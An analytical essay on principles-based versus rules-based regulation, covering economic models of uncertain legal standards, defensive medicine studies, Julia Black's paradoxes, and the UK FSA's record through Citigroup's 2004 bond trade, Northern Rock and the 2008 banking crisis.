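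Stricter wording has limited effect without that scrutiny. Nelson describes a 1995 experiment in which professional tax preparers faced either a stricter or a looser standard for the positions they could take on a client's return. Those under the stricter standard read the evidence more generously, and their returns were just as aggressive.

A principle does little good either if nobody enforces it. From 1991, the UK's Financial Reporting Review Panel could reject accounts that followed every rule but failed to give "a true and fair view", and directors risked having to pay for the corrections themselves. McBarnet found that, a decade later, the panel had never used this power against creative compliance. Only once, against a small company, had it used a related requirement to report the substance of a transaction and not just its legal form. The panel's chairman called its powers "draconian",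 and McBarnet thought the panel feared legal challenges and damaging precedents. In practice, the panel tended to make companies follow the detailed rules, even where there was strong opinion that the resulting accounts were misleading.

Strictly enforcing the letter of a rule can create a loophole. In 1981 a UK court convicted directors of a company called Argyll for including in its accounts a business that it did not yet fully own. They argued that Argyll effectively controlled the business, so leaving it out would have been misleading. The Department of Trade then said that companies had to keep strictly to the legal definitions. Companies with orphan subsidiaries later cited the case and the department's statement to argue that the law required them to leave those subsidiaries' debts out of their accounts.

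## Do open principles lead to evasion, excessive caution, or both?

Open principles can lead to both excessive caution and evasion, because uncertainty about the law gives a firm one reason to do more and another to do less. Some critics say that a firm facing a vague duty does more than the aim requires, to be safe. Others say that it does as little as it can and argues about the wording if anyone objects. The accounting studies gave some support to both complaints, since vague standards made finance chiefs more careful but gave auditors less to cite against a client.

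### When the firm does not know where the line is

The standard economic model of this problem is in Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). In the model, a firm chooses the level of safety spending that minimises the sum of that spending and its expected penalty. If the law is vague, a firm that skimps may escape punishment, which weakens its reason to take care. But extra care also lowers the chance of any penalty, which gives the firm a reason to do more than the law is likely to require.

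Suppose a rule requires a firm to spend 100 on safety, and the fine for spending less is 150. The firm spends 100, because that is cheaper than the fine. Now suppose a principle requires "adequate" spending, and a court will later decide that this meant anywhere from 80 to 120, with every figure equally likely. A firm that spends 100 now has an even chance of a fine, so it expects to pay 175 in total. Each additional 1 it spends cuts the chance of a fine by one in 40, which lowers the expected fine by 3.75, so the firm keeps spending until it reaches 120, where it can't be fined.

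If the fine is 110, the firm would still obey the rule, because complying costs 100. Under the principle, the firm would have to spend 120 to be certain of avoiding the fine. If it spent only part of that, the expected fine would exceed the amount saved. Its cheapest choice is to spend nothing and pay the 110.

| Fine | Spending under a rule set at 100 | Spending under a principle that may mean 80 to 120 |
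|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 100 | 0 |
| 150 | 100 | 120 |

The same principle can lead some firms to evasion and others to excessive caution, even within one industry. Suppose a firm must spend 120 to be safe from a fine of 200, and the regulator has a 75 per cent chance of investigating a well-known bank but only a 55 per cent chance of investigating an obscure broker. If neither spends anything on compliance, the bank's expected fine is 150 and the broker's is 110. The bank therefore spends 120 and the broker spends nothing. With the same fine and chances of investigation, both would have obeyed a specific rule that cost less than 110 to follow.

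A vaguer rule makes the firm more cautious up to a point, after which it stops trying to comply. If the fine is 150 and the requirement could be anywhere from 60 to 140, the firm spends 140. If the range widens to 40 to 160, guaranteeing compliance would cost 160, which is more than the fine, so the firm spends nothing.

### The price of a near miss

These jumps are so large partly because the firm pays the same fine for narrowly missing the line as for doing nothing to comply. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1985), an earlier version of the paper, compares two ways of setting damages. In the first, a court charges a firm that falls short for all the harm its conduct can be expected to cause. Damages then jump from nothing to a large sum at the line, and vagueness can lead to too much care or too little. In the second, the court charges only for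 the harm beyond what a compliant firm would have caused, so a near miss costs almost nothing and vagueness leads only to too little care.

The second kind of penalty is easier to correct. Suppose the firm pays 1.25 for every 1 by which its spending falls short. It would obey the rule exactly, but under the principle it would spend only 88. Calfee and Craswell showed that the regulator should charge the extra harm divided by the chance that a firm taking the right amount of care would still have to pay. If 100 is the right amount of care, the last 1 spent prevents harm worth 1. A firm that spends 100 has a one in two chance of having to pay, so the fine should be 2 for every 1 of shortfall, and the firm then spends 100. A real regulator would struggle to estimate that chance.

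It would not be enough for courts to get the requirement right on average. The principle in the example averages 100, and an appendix to the 1985 paper shows that errors in both directions do not generally cancel out. If the court charges for all the expected harm, too little care is most likely where proper care means reducing the risk of an accident almost to zero. A firm that falls slightly short then causes little expected harm, so it gains little by making sure it complies. Firms that dislike risk lean further towards caution.

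In the model, the firm knows the odds and cares only about money. A real firm may also want to avoid accidents as an end in itself, or because its customers would leave. Few firms would respond to a vague duty by spending nothing, but some may spend only enough to show that they did something.

### Caution that protects the wrong person

In the worked example, extra spending means extra safety. But a firm that fears a lawsuit will spend on whatever a court is likely to accept, which may do little for the people the law is meant to protect.

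The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz described one form of this problem in *The 'Principles' Paradox* (2008). He argued that a person who faces unpredictable liability tends to adopt the most conservative reading of a principle, especially if that person is rich enough to be worth suing. That reading then works as a rule. Worse, it is a rule that came from fear of liability, and no drafter considered whether it served the principle's aim. Schwarcz made an exception for a regime that lets people exercise judgement in good faith without fear of liability.

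The trustee who looks after the interests of a company's bondholders is in this position. If the company defaults, the law requires the trustee to act as a prudent person would in managing their own affairs. The Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2020) describes the trustee's decisions after a default, such as whether to demand early repayment of the whole debt or sell the assets that secure it. These decisions are hard to get right, and investors who lose money often blame whoever has the money to compensate them. A trustee might therefore choose the course that is easiest to defend in court, even when a bolder one would probably recover more money.

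Medicine offers better measurements. American doctors owe their patients reasonable care, and a court may decide what that required after something has gone wrong. Defensive medicine means ordering tests or treatment chiefly to guard against a lawsuit. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) compared states that had limited doctors' liability with states that had not. It used data on all elderly patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990 under Medicare, the US public insurance programme. Reforms that directly limited liability, such as caps on damages, cut medical spending by 5 to 9 per cent, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications.

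*The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, NBER's summary of the work, reports two findings that fit the defensive explanation. Reforms that limited liability only indirectly had no substantial effect on spending. Direct reforms saved more on patients with ischaemic heart disease than on those who had suffered a heart attack. The patients with ischaemic heart disease were less severely ill, so the case for intensive treatment was more often marginal, and doctors had more room to order it to protect themselves from liability.

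States that limit liability may differ from other states in ways that also affect spending. To avoid this problem, Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared patients within the US military health system. Active-duty members of the armed forces cannot sue over their care in a military hospital. Their families can sue over care in the same hospital, and anyone can sue over care in a civilian one. When bases closed their hospitals, patients had to go elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health. Frakes and Gruber found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients, though they called the evidence suggestive. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, the research team attributed much of the difference to fewer diagnostic tests and described the effect on national spending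 as limited.

Others doubt that limiting liability saves even that much overall. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*, a re-examination of damage caps published by the Cato Institute, puts the saving Kessler and McClellan found from caps at 4 to 5 per cent once their later work is included. It also argues that a lower risk of lawsuits could raise spending, for two reasons. Doctors who avoid risky work for fear of being sued might do more of it, and doctors who earn money from risky services would have less reason to hold back. Fear of liability can lead to too many tests and too few difficult procedures at the same time.

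These studies measure the effect of liability under a vague duty. The reforms and the military immunity changed what doctors stood to lose but left the duty of reasonable care as vague as before. The results support the claim that people under such a duty take costly precautions that do little good, but they do not show how much a precise duty would have saved.

### The charge that principles license minimal conduct

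Other critics think principles are too lenient on firms. Black reports that they call principles-based regulation a licence for "backsliding", in which firms do the minimum and regulators let them because no detailed rule obliges anyone to act. The US National Association of Insurance Commissioners blamed a move to principles for the savings and loan crisis, in which many American mortgage lenders failed. It also warned that firms could exploit a principle's ambiguities in court at consumers' expense.

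The charge that open principles lead to evasion is most plausible when the regulator would have trouble proving a breach. A firm has little to argue about when an inspector tells it that the rules require fire doors of a certain size. But if the inspector says that it lacks "a safe system of work", the firm can answer that it reads the phrase differently. The regulator then has to persuade the firm to accept its reading, and a firm that wants to delay has good reason to refuse.

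Vague aims also make it hard to tell how well a firm is meeting them. *Principles based regulation* (Black, 2007) discusses the FSA's programme to make firms treat customers fairly. Firms had to assess their performance, find gaps and draw up plans, probably at great cost, but the FSA had not set clear outcomes they could easily measure themselves against. Without such outcomes, a firm cannot tell when it has done enough, and the regulator has trouble showing that a firm has done too little.

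Firms often ask for clearer law, which is odd if vagueness mainly helps them. Baker and Raskolnikov offer an explanation in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*. A well-advised firm has already chosen the level of effort that suits it best, so when the law becomes vaguer, it gains little by adjusting that effort and faces a higher chance that the regulator will object. Large corporations therefore lobby agencies to clarify vague requirements, and will accept less favourable terms in return. In the paper's example, a firm facing a fine of 150 would prefer a rule set at 115 to a principle that averages 100, because it would have to spend 120 to be safe under the principle.

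That argument depends on how the regulator enforces the law. Baker and Raskolnikov found that greater uncertainty harms firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that a firm that strays further from what the law requires is more likely to face action (*Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Vagueness does not harm firms when nobody enforces the principle, as with the British accounting panel that never used its strongest power against creative compliance.

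In *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, the Canadian legal scholar Cristie Ford drew a similar lesson from the crisis. She argues that principles are risky without an effective regulatory presence, but that rushing to write more rules would be the wrong response. Detailed rules do not make a reluctant regulator enforce them. Black notes that Canadian securities regulators faced complaints of lax enforcement under a detailed rulebook.

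### Black's seven paradoxes

Black thinks the supporters and critics of principles-based regulation can both be right about different parts of the same regime. She identifies seven paradoxes. In each, a benefit of the approach comes with a tendency to undermine it.

| Paradox | What principles can offer | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive | General words leave room for judgement | Officials settle on a specific meaning that outsiders may not know |
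| Communicative | Plain words tell managers what a requirement is for | Lawyers and regulators read the words differently, and guidance piles up |
| Compliance | Firms can choose their own methods | Firms that are unsure what will pass choose cautious or identical ones |
| Enforcement | Regulators can act against conduct that nobody foresaw | Weak enforcement costs principles their credibility, and harsh enforcement makes firms demand rules |
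| Internal management | Compliance staff gain influence | Weak compliance departments cannot cope with the extra judgements |
| Ethical | Firms consider what is right | Firms calculate what they can get away with |
| Trust | Firms and regulators come to trust each other | The approach does not work unless they already do |

The compliance paradox includes Schwarcz's argument and adds a second cause of uniformity. Firms that don't know what a regulator will accept hire consultants, who sell much the same system to each client. Black saw this happening after the FSA began pressing firms to treat customers fairly. She mentions anecdotal reports of an "arms race" in which financial institutions bought the latest and most expensive compliance models. Nobody had yet studied in detail what firms were doing, so her account of the consultants' influence was partly conjecture. If her account is right,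 firms can spend heavily under a flexible principle and still end up with standard procedures that suit few of them well.

The enforcement paradox arises because a principle looks optional if the regulator never penalises firms for breaching it alone, but a firm that complied as it saw fit can fairly complain if the regulator later announces a stricter reading. The FSA did fine firms for breaching principles alone. In the 1990s its predecessor, the Securities and Investments Board, ordered firms to review pensions they had sold to unsuitable customers. It relied on broadly worded requirements to know the customer and give suitable advice, although regulators had taken no action while firms were selling the pensions. Critics called this retrospective, but the board had enough political support to proceed.

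A regulator without that support may back down, which the legal scholar Christine Parker calls the "compliance trap". Firms contest tough enforcement, and if politicians do not treat the law as morally serious, the regulator avoids conflict by going easier on everyone. Black suspects that regulators who rely on principles are especially prone to this, because firms have more to contest.

The internal management paradox concerns the people in a firm who have to apply a principle. A compliance officer who wants to stop a profitable deal can point to a precise rule, but under a principle has to persuade colleagues who earn more and may outrank them. Black cites a PwC survey in which 30 per cent of financial institutions said their board's incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant obstacle. More than 40 per cent said their systems for managing operational risk, which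 includes legal and compliance risk, were much less developed than those for risks such as bad loans.

Black concludes that principles strengthen compliance departments that are already strong and may overload the rest. Switching to detailed rules would not necessarily help the weak ones. She says that extensive research on internal compliance treats the form of the rules as irrelevant, but she infers this because the studies never discuss it, which is weak evidence either way.

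The ethical paradox follows from interpretive risk, because a firm that must guess how a regulator will read a principle has to decide how much risk of guessing wrong to accept. Consultants advised firms to weigh the cost of complying against the risk of fines and damage to their reputation, which is close to the calculation in Craswell and Calfee's model. Black worries that managers who think this way will come to see breaking the law as one of their options. Compliance staff may also say that the business "owns" the risk, while the business relies on their advice, so nobody takes responsibility for the moral decision. Black adds that this can also happen under detailed rules.

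### Why trust has to come first

Black explains that a regulator can reduce interpretive risk by issuing guidance, which makes a wrong reading less likely, or by enforcing leniently, which reduces the consequences of one. Lenient enforcement might include a defence for firms that took proper care. In the worked example, guidance that narrows the possible requirement to between 95 and 105 leads the firm to spend 105, whether the fine is 110 or 150. The guidance prevents both the neglect and most of the excess spending, but officials can write it only if they know roughly what the right answer is.

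Leniency works only if the regulator can recognise an honest attempt to comply. If it excused every firm that had spent at least 100, a firm would spend exactly 100 at either fine. If it forgave half of all offenders regardless of what they had done, an expected fine of 150 would fall to 75, and the firm would spend nothing. Outsiders find it hard to tell which firms made an honest attempt, since a firm can produce records of careful deliberation after deciding on other grounds.

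Black's final paradox is that principles-based regulation depends on trust but can also build it. A firm has to trust the regulator to state its aims clearly, apply them predictably and not punish reasonable judgements in hindsight. The regulator has to trust the firm to pursue those aims even when a less costly interpretation is available. Each can learn to trust the other through repeated discussion of real cases. A firm that brings its doubts to the regulator and gets a fair answer is more likely to come back, and the regulator learns which firms raise problems early.

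But the discussions have this effect only if they are candid, and admitting doubts is risky for a firm that expects the regulator to use them against it. A distrustful firm will consult its lawyers instead and send the regulator only what they approve. The regulator then sees little reason to trust the firm and demands more detail. Black therefore argues that principles-based regulation can work only if a high level of trust already exists, because otherwise the principles have no effect on how anyone behaves.

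She offers this as an argument, not a finding, and it may be too strong. Participants might start with modest trust and build on it if early mistakes do little harm. Where one mistake could do great damage, a regulator has less reason to trust a firm that has not yet earned it.

Good relations with a regulator also do little to reassure a firm that others can sue. Under the FSA's regime, customers could not sue a firm merely for breaching an FSA principle, and the FSA had to show that the firm was at fault. In the United States, where much enforcement happens through private lawsuits, Black thought principles-based regulation would work only if the culture of litigation were restrained.

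## What was the FSA's principles-based regulation, and did it cause the failures of 2007 and 2008?

The UK's Financial Services Authority regulated almost all of the country's financial industry, from high-street banks and insurers to bond dealers. Its prudential supervisors checked whether firms had enough capital and cash to survive bad times, and its conduct supervisors checked how firms treated customers and behaved in markets. In 2007 the FSA began to promote itself as a principles-based regulator. Later that year savers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, and in 2008 the government had to rescue much larger banks. By March 2009 the FSA had stopped describing itself as principles-based, and critics were blaming principles-based regulation for the failures. Whether they were right depends on what the FSA did under that name and how much of it applied to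 banks.

### Eleven principles and a long handbook

The FSA's long handbook began with eleven short, broad principles, called the Principles for Businesses, which were legally binding. Under Principle 2, a firm had to "conduct its business with due skill, care and diligence". Principle 3 required firms to take reasonable care to organise and control their affairs, with adequate systems for managing risk, and Principle 6 required them to treat customers fairly.

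*Principles-Based Regulation: Focusing on the Outcomes that Matter*, which the FSA published in April 2007, gave four reasons for relying more on principles, as summarised by Black. First, detailed rules had not prevented misconduct such as the mis-selling of financial products to the public. Second, requirements about outcomes would last longer in a fast-changing market. Third, senior managers and small firms could understand principles more easily than a mass of detail. Fourth, the volume of detail led firms to focus on the letter of the rules rather than their purpose. However, the failure of detailed rules to prevent mis-selling did not show that principles would prevent it.

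The FSA did cut some rules. Investment Executive reported that its new book of conduct rules would be about half the length of the old one, although the FSA kept detail where EU directives required it or where nothing else was practical. The FSA also cut its money-laundering rules to two pages and relied on guidance from an industry group. Black calls this low-hanging fruit, since the deleted rules had mostly repeated the law or that guidance. On other topics, the FSA offered to "confirm" guidance that trade bodies had written. A firm that followed confirmed guidance could cite it in its defence, and the FSA would not use it against firms that chose another method.

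Besides a shorter rulebook, well-managed firms could expect lighter supervision and possibly lower capital requirements, according to Professional Adviser's *FSA to reward good 'principles' practise*. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a firm's losses, so lower requirements would let trusted firms operate with a smaller buffer. Compliance Week reported that British businesses were enthusiastic about the plans, though sceptics thought the benefits might prove illusory.

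### The contest with New York

The idea also appealed to politicians because London and New York were competing for financial business that could move easily between them. A 2007 McKinsey report for New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer recommended that the United States adopt one set of principles for regulators and another for firms. Black notes that the US Treasury Secretary, Hank Paulson, also suggested moving towards the British approach. Ford observes that Paulson emphasised the lighter burden on firms more than the quality of the oversight. Others thought London was winning business because its standards were lower, especially on its junior stock market. Officials in London denied this.

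In this contest, people came to use "principles-based" to mean much the same as "light touch", or supervision that interferes little. Charlie McCreevy, the EU commissioner for financial services, used the two terms together in a speech in September 2007, the month of the run on Northern Rock. *The Turner Review* (2009), the inquiry into the crisis by the FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner, said that "light touch" had always been something of a caricature and that the FSA had never used the term.

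### Citigroup's bond trades

By then the FSA had used its principles against one of the world's largest banks. In July 2004 Citigroup encouraged its European government bond traders in London to make more profit by taking more risk with the bank's own money. MTS, an electronic bond trading platform, required dealers to keep quoting firm prices for certain bonds, so it always displayed a large quantity of bids. The traders saw an opportunity in this. They made a plan, which they nicknamed "Dr Evil" in one message, and adapted their software to accept many bids at once.

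The FSA's *Final Notice* (2005) reports that on the morning of 2 August 2004 the traders built up a very large position, partly by buying about 66,000 futures contracts, whose prices move closely with bond prices. Then they sold €11.3 billion of bonds on MTS in 18 seconds, about as much as the platform normally traded in a day. They had meant to sell €8 billion to €9 billion, but they placed extra orders to allow for many failing, and they sent some orders again when confirmations were slow to arrive. Including sales elsewhere, they sold €3.8 billion more than they intended. They bought that amount back within about an hour, after prices fell, and made a profit of $18.2 million on the day.

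The quantity on offer in the 119 bonds Citigroup had targeted fell from €12.4 billion to €195 million within ten minutes, and some other dealers temporarily withdrew from the platform. In a sample of seven bonds, prices fell by 0.15 to 0.37 per cent, and most regained about half of that loss within an hour.

The FSA based its case against Citigroup on two of its principles rather than a detailed rule. It found that the bank had breached Principle 2 by paying too little attention to the likely effect on MTS and by not setting a clear limit on the size of the trade. It also found that the bank had breached Principle 3, because the traders had not properly explained the strategy to senior managers or consulted the bank's control staff. Citigroup had to give up its profit of £9.96 million and pay a further £4 million.

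The case illustrates the main advantage of a principle, since few rule-writers would have thought to forbid this use of a spreadsheet. It also illustrates the main complaint about principles. The FSA did not find that the bank had breached Principle 5, which deals with market conduct, and a senior Citigroup executive insisted that the bank "did not break any rules", according to GlobalCapital's *FSA sends confusing signal with £14m Citigroup fine*. The finance professor Varma (2005), in *FSA Fine on Citigroup is total nonsense*, argued that if the trade was proper in itself, it was hard to see why the traders needed clearance from senior managers.

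A partial answer to Varma's objection is that a bank has its own reasons to control very large trades, and this one exceeded its approved size. A senior manager had authorised a position equivalent to between 25,000 and 40,000 futures on German ten-year bonds, but the traders built up about 55,000. Even so, other banks could not tell whether the same trade would have been acceptable if properly authorised, or how much disruption was too much. In *Citigroup fine sends City a chilling message*, the litigation lawyer Warren-Smith warned that the decision could affect every regulated firm.

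The fine also marked a change of policy. When the FSA was new, its chairman and chief executive had assured firms that it would not punish them for breaching a principle alone. By Black's count from the FSA's annual reports, cases based on principles alone made up 30 per cent of its enforcement actions in 2006–07 and 44 per cent a year later.

### Treating Customers Fairly

The FSA's most ambitious use of a principle was its Treating Customers Fairly programme, which was based on Principle 6 and applied only to retail customers, meaning ordinary members of the public. Firms had to deliver six broad outcomes, which the FSA had developed separately from its detailed rules, and produce management information to prove it. They had to test their own sales staff with "mystery shoppers" and show that they treated customers fairly at every stage, from product design and sales commission to after-sales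 service.

Firms and the FSA argued over what counted as proof. Some firms wanted to use surveys in which customers said they were satisfied. The FSA replied that customers often can't judge a complicated financial product, so they may be satisfied with an unsuitable one. A detailed rule that required a satisfaction survey would have settled the argument in the firms' favour.

Black considers the programme very far from light touch, and gives several reasons why the FSA could be so intrusive with retail firms but not with the big banks' trading and corporate business. Britain had a long history of mis-selling, and consumers are also voters. Retail firms cannot easily move abroad, so ministers worried less about losing them to New York.

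Black describes how demanding the programme was but not how much it improved sales practices, so the account doesn't show that this intrusive supervision was effective. British firms later paid more than £38 billion in compensation for mis-selling payment protection insurance, some of which they had sold while the programme was running. In 2010 the government also criticised the FSA for paying too little attention to retail regulation.

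### Northern Rock

Northern Rock lent to home buyers and raised much of the money through short-term borrowing in financial markets. When lending in those markets largely stopped in August 2007, it could no longer replace the loans that fell due. In September it asked the Bank of England for emergency help, and savers rushed to withdraw their deposits. The government nationalised it in early 2008.

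The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) reports that, eighteen months before Northern Rock's rescue, an FSA panel decided the bank needed only the lightest supervision and extended the interval between major risk reviews from two years to three. The FSA's own auditors later examined its supervision of the bank from January 2005 to August 2007. 4ni's *FSA Admits 'Failings' Over Northern Rock* (2008) reports their findings that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about how changing markets threatened the business model, and that nobody senior had properly checked the supervisors' work. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* adds that the team had too few people and left some key meetings unrecorded.

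Ford adds that turnover among Northern Rock's supervisors was extraordinarily high and that they had very little contact with the bank's executives. According to Black, the FSA's plan called for "close and continuous" monitoring of the bank, and the rest of the FSA assumed this was happening, but the monitoring was remote and occasional.

The authorities had some warning. According to a newspaper report cited by Ford, an FSA exercise in 2004 had identified the danger that Northern Rock posed to the financial system. The National Audit Office found in *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA recognised gaps in their ability to deal with a failing bank that same year, but did not make closing them a priority.

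The auditors mainly criticized the FSA's people and management, not the form of its rules, and the FSA's board agreed. In March 2008 the board confirmed its support for "more principles-based regulation" in a statement that Mondo Visione published. Langton (2008), in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*, reported that Hector Sants, the chief executive, accepted that the supervision had been unacceptable but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome.

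### Sants's speech and intensive supervision

The FSA kept the principles-based label after Northern Rock failed, but dropped it after the wider banking collapse in the autumn of 2008. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, in *Banking Crisis*, concluded that the FSA had "failed dreadfully" in supervising banks. On 12 March 2009, six days before the Turner Review, Sants announced a new approach in a speech, and the law firm Katten published long extracts from it.

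Sants is best remembered for saying in a speech that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles" and that people "should be very frightened of the FSA". The rest of the speech was less of a break with the past. Sants thought people had misunderstood the phrase "principles-based" and preferred "outcomes-focused". The FSA would still tell firms broadly what it expected and judge them by the results. Sants said it had adapted its old approach but had "not jettisoned it", according to *People should be frightened of FSA, says Sants*.

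The FSA called the new approach "intensive supervision". Supervisors would assess the judgements of a firm's senior managers and step in if they thought a strategy was too dangerous.

| | Before the crisis | Under intensive supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Main question about a bank | Does it have the right systems and reporting lines? | Is the business itself sound? |
| Supervisory staff | Too few to supervise Northern Rock properly | 280 more, an increase of 30 per cent |
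| Longest gap between full reviews of a major firm | Three years | Two years |
| Candidates for senior posts | Checked mainly for past dishonesty | Also tested for competence, with 332 interviews and 25 rejections from October 2008 to January 2010 |
| Penalties | Generally lower than in the United States | Up 53 per cent in 2009–10, with a new scale based on income |

Under the new scale, which the FSA announced in March 2010, it could fine a firm up to 20 per cent of its revenue from the business at fault, and an individual up to 40 per cent of a year's pay and benefits from the job concerned. Fines for serious market abuse by individuals would start at £100,000. The FSA had also begun to punish executives personally. In May 2008 it fined the chief executive of Land of Leather, a furniture retailer, £14,000 for letting untrained staff sell payment protection insurance. This was its first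 fine on the head of a publicly quoted company.

Supervisors also interfered more in business decisions. By November 2009 the FSA had made some deposit-takers compete less on price and had kept some new firms out of retail banking, according to MLex's *Intensive Supervision, delivering the best outcomes* (2009). Sants conceded that some of these judgements would prove wrong, and that excessive intervention could stifle innovation.

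### The case for blaming the method

Critics who blame principles-based regulation for the crisis have a coherent argument. If firms decide how to meet a broad aim, the regulator depends on their judgement. The critics argue that the FSA relied on that judgement too much and that nobody stopped managers from taking excessive risks.

The Turner Review supports much of this. Before the crisis, the FSA believed that markets generally corrected themselves and that a bank's managers, with suitable systems and skilled staff, could judge its risks better than a regulator could. After reviewing a bank, supervisors therefore tended to ask for changes to its organisation and reporting procedures, and seldom challenged its strategy. They looked for signs of dishonesty in candidates for important jobs but left the bank to judge their competence.

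In official reports, the FSA and its successors reached similar conclusions about two banks that the government rescued in 2008. In 2011 the FSA attributed the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland largely to its managers' poor decisions, including the purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. It also criticised its own supervisors for doing too little to analyse the quality of the bank's assets. In 2015 the FSA's successors held the board of HBOS responsible for that bank's failure, and concluded that supervisors had trusted its managers too much and had not tested their claims enough.

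This trust was closely connected to principles-based regulation, because reliance on firms' internal management is one of the five practices by which Black defines the substance of that approach. The trust also came from the law passed in 2000 that governed the FSA, which required it to have regard to the responsibilities of a firm's managers, whatever kind of rulebook it used. The FSA increasingly cited this provision to explain why it did not interfere in business decisions.

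Ford accepts that leaving details to industry is a weak point. Regulators expected banks at least to protect themselves, but many banks did not. Their staff put too much faith in numerical models and tended to think alike. Banks sold many of the loans they made, so they had less reason to care whether borrowers would repay. They also paid their chief executives for short-term earnings. A regulator that asks such a firm to assess its own risks will get an optimistic answer, even if the firm's staff are honest.

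The programme to protect retail customers may also have done harm by taking up staff time. Ford notes that the FSA's Major Retail Groups Division shrank by some twenty people between 2004 and 2008, while it had to introduce Treating Customers Fairly and new capital rules on top of its ordinary assessments of firms' risks. Across the FSA, about 60 per cent of the relevant resources went to conduct and 40 per cent to prudential work, and after the crisis the FSA reversed the proportions. A demanding principle takes up supervisors' time as well as firms', but nobody has shown that the programme took staff away from supervising Northern Rock.

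### Politics and thin supervision

Turner, by contrast, emphasized political pressure when he spoke to the Treasury Committee. He said that before the crisis, politicians on both sides of the House of Commons asked why the FSA was so "heavy and intrusive", and that the FSA was never pressed to look harder at banks' business models. Black writes that in that climate, the worst thing the FSA could do was cause London to lose business.

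A regulator with detailed rules would have faced the same pressure. It might have resisted a little better, because officials have to amend a rule in public but can relax their reading of a principle without telling anyone. But under either rules or principles, politicians who want lighter supervision can also get it by keeping the regulator short of staff.

Supervision was even thinner at the American Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). From 2004 it allowed the largest investment banks to calculate their capital needs with their own risk models if they voluntarily accepted its oversight. Ford reports that the office overseeing the five firms had seven staff and no director. It completed no inspections in the eighteen months before one of the firms, Bear Stearns, collapsed. The banks overvalued assets that were hard to sell and kept too little capital.

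Ford mentions that the United States, which has a reputation for rules-based regulation, fared no better than Britain. But the SEC's programme is poor evidence that detailed rules failed, because it let firms use their own judgement, much as critics complain that principles do. Other American problems arose where there was little regulation of any kind, as with the agencies that rated the safety of complex investments.

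### Four countries compared

Ordinary American banks provide a better comparison, because examiners supervised them closely. For the Turner Review, the FSA compared bank supervision in four countries and described the American and Spanish approaches as much more intensive than the British one and in some ways more rule-based. A single American agency had more than 30 staff working on site at a bank the size of Citibank, checking individual loan files. Even after its expansion, the FSA planned only 10 to 20 staff for a major British bank, with none permanently on site.

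| | Style of supervision | Position in March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Intensive, with many examiners on site | Bank failures |
| Spain | Intensive | Less affected so far |
| United Kingdom | Fewer supervisors per bank | Bank failures |
| Canada | Fewer supervisors per bank | Less affected so far |

The FSA concluded that supervisory style had no clear correlation with success. Four countries are too few to prove this, and the table shows conditions in the middle of a crisis. Spain had to seek European aid for its banks in 2012, which leaves Canada as the only clear success among the four. Even so, it is hard to argue from these cases that a longer rulebook or more examiners would have been enough to save the British banks.

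The FSA's explanations for the better results are more favourable to rules. It suggested that Canada may have benefited from a leverage ratio, which limits a bank's assets relative to its capital. Canada also required government insurance on any mortgage with a deposit of less than 20 per cent. Spain required banks to make "dynamic" provisions, setting money aside in good years for later losses. These were fairly simple, fixed requirements that did not depend on a supervisor noticing a problem.

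### Detailed rules about capital

British banks were subject to rules as well as principles. The rules on how much capital they needed came largely from Basel II, an international agreement that EU law made binding. Sants acknowledged in the 2009 speech that prudential regulation needed rules. Most of the FSA's prudential work on banks before the crisis was negotiating and introducing the Basel II rules. That left supervisors with less time for the risk that a bank would run short of cash if lenders did not renew their loans to it, which is how Northern Rock failed.

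Basel II is hard to classify as rules-based or principles-based because it combined exact formulas with trust in banks' own risk models. It required a bank's capital to equal at least 8 per cent of its risk-adjusted assets. Suppose a bank held £100 billion of mortgages. If the regulator counted them at half their value, the bank would need £4 billion of capital. If the regulator let the bank use its own model, and the model counted them at 15 per cent of their value, the bank would need only £1.2 billion. The 8 per cent requirement was a strict rule, but a bank using its own model largely controlled the asset figure it applied to.

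Supporters of principles can therefore point out that banks failed on capital, where the regime's rules were most detailed. Opponents can reply that those rules had a central gap, where the regulator again relied on the firm. The FSA's report on the Royal Bank of Scotland suggests that both have a point, since the FSA blamed the managers for running the bank with too little capital and the international rules for allowing it.

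### Was the FSA principles-based enough?

Black goes further than the other defenders of principles and argues that the problem may have been too little principles-based regulation of banks. The FSA's own examples of principles-based regulation were Treating Customers Fairly and the fines it based solely on breaches of its principles, but neither spread to prudential supervision.

The way the FSA assessed risk supports Black's description. To decide how closely to watch a firm, supervisors scored the risks it posed to the FSA's legal objectives. A separate part of the organisation had designed this system at about the same time as the Principles, and supervisors did not use the Principles in scoring. Officials usually turned to them only later, when considering whether to punish a firm. The Principles therefore had little to do with the decision to let three years pass between reviews of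 Northern Rock.

More attention to principles would not necessarily have saved Northern Rock. Principle 4 already required every firm to have adequate financial resources, so the FSA had a legal basis for challenging the bank's funding. It lacked the staff, the information and the inclination to do so. Even supervisors who knew the Principles well would have needed to understand why borrowing short-term to fund mortgages was dangerous, and to believe it strongly enough to confront a profitable bank.

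Black's argument also risks making principles-based regulation impossible to fault. If the method by definition includes alert, well-staffed supervision, then any regulator that supervises badly was not really practising it. Ford's defence has the same weakness, because she says that the approach, "properly understood", requires a capable regulator and meaningful enforcement. That is reasonable as an ideal, but a government choosing between forms of regulation has to consider the regulator it is likely to get, and a method that works only with an unusually good regulator is riskier than its advocates admit.

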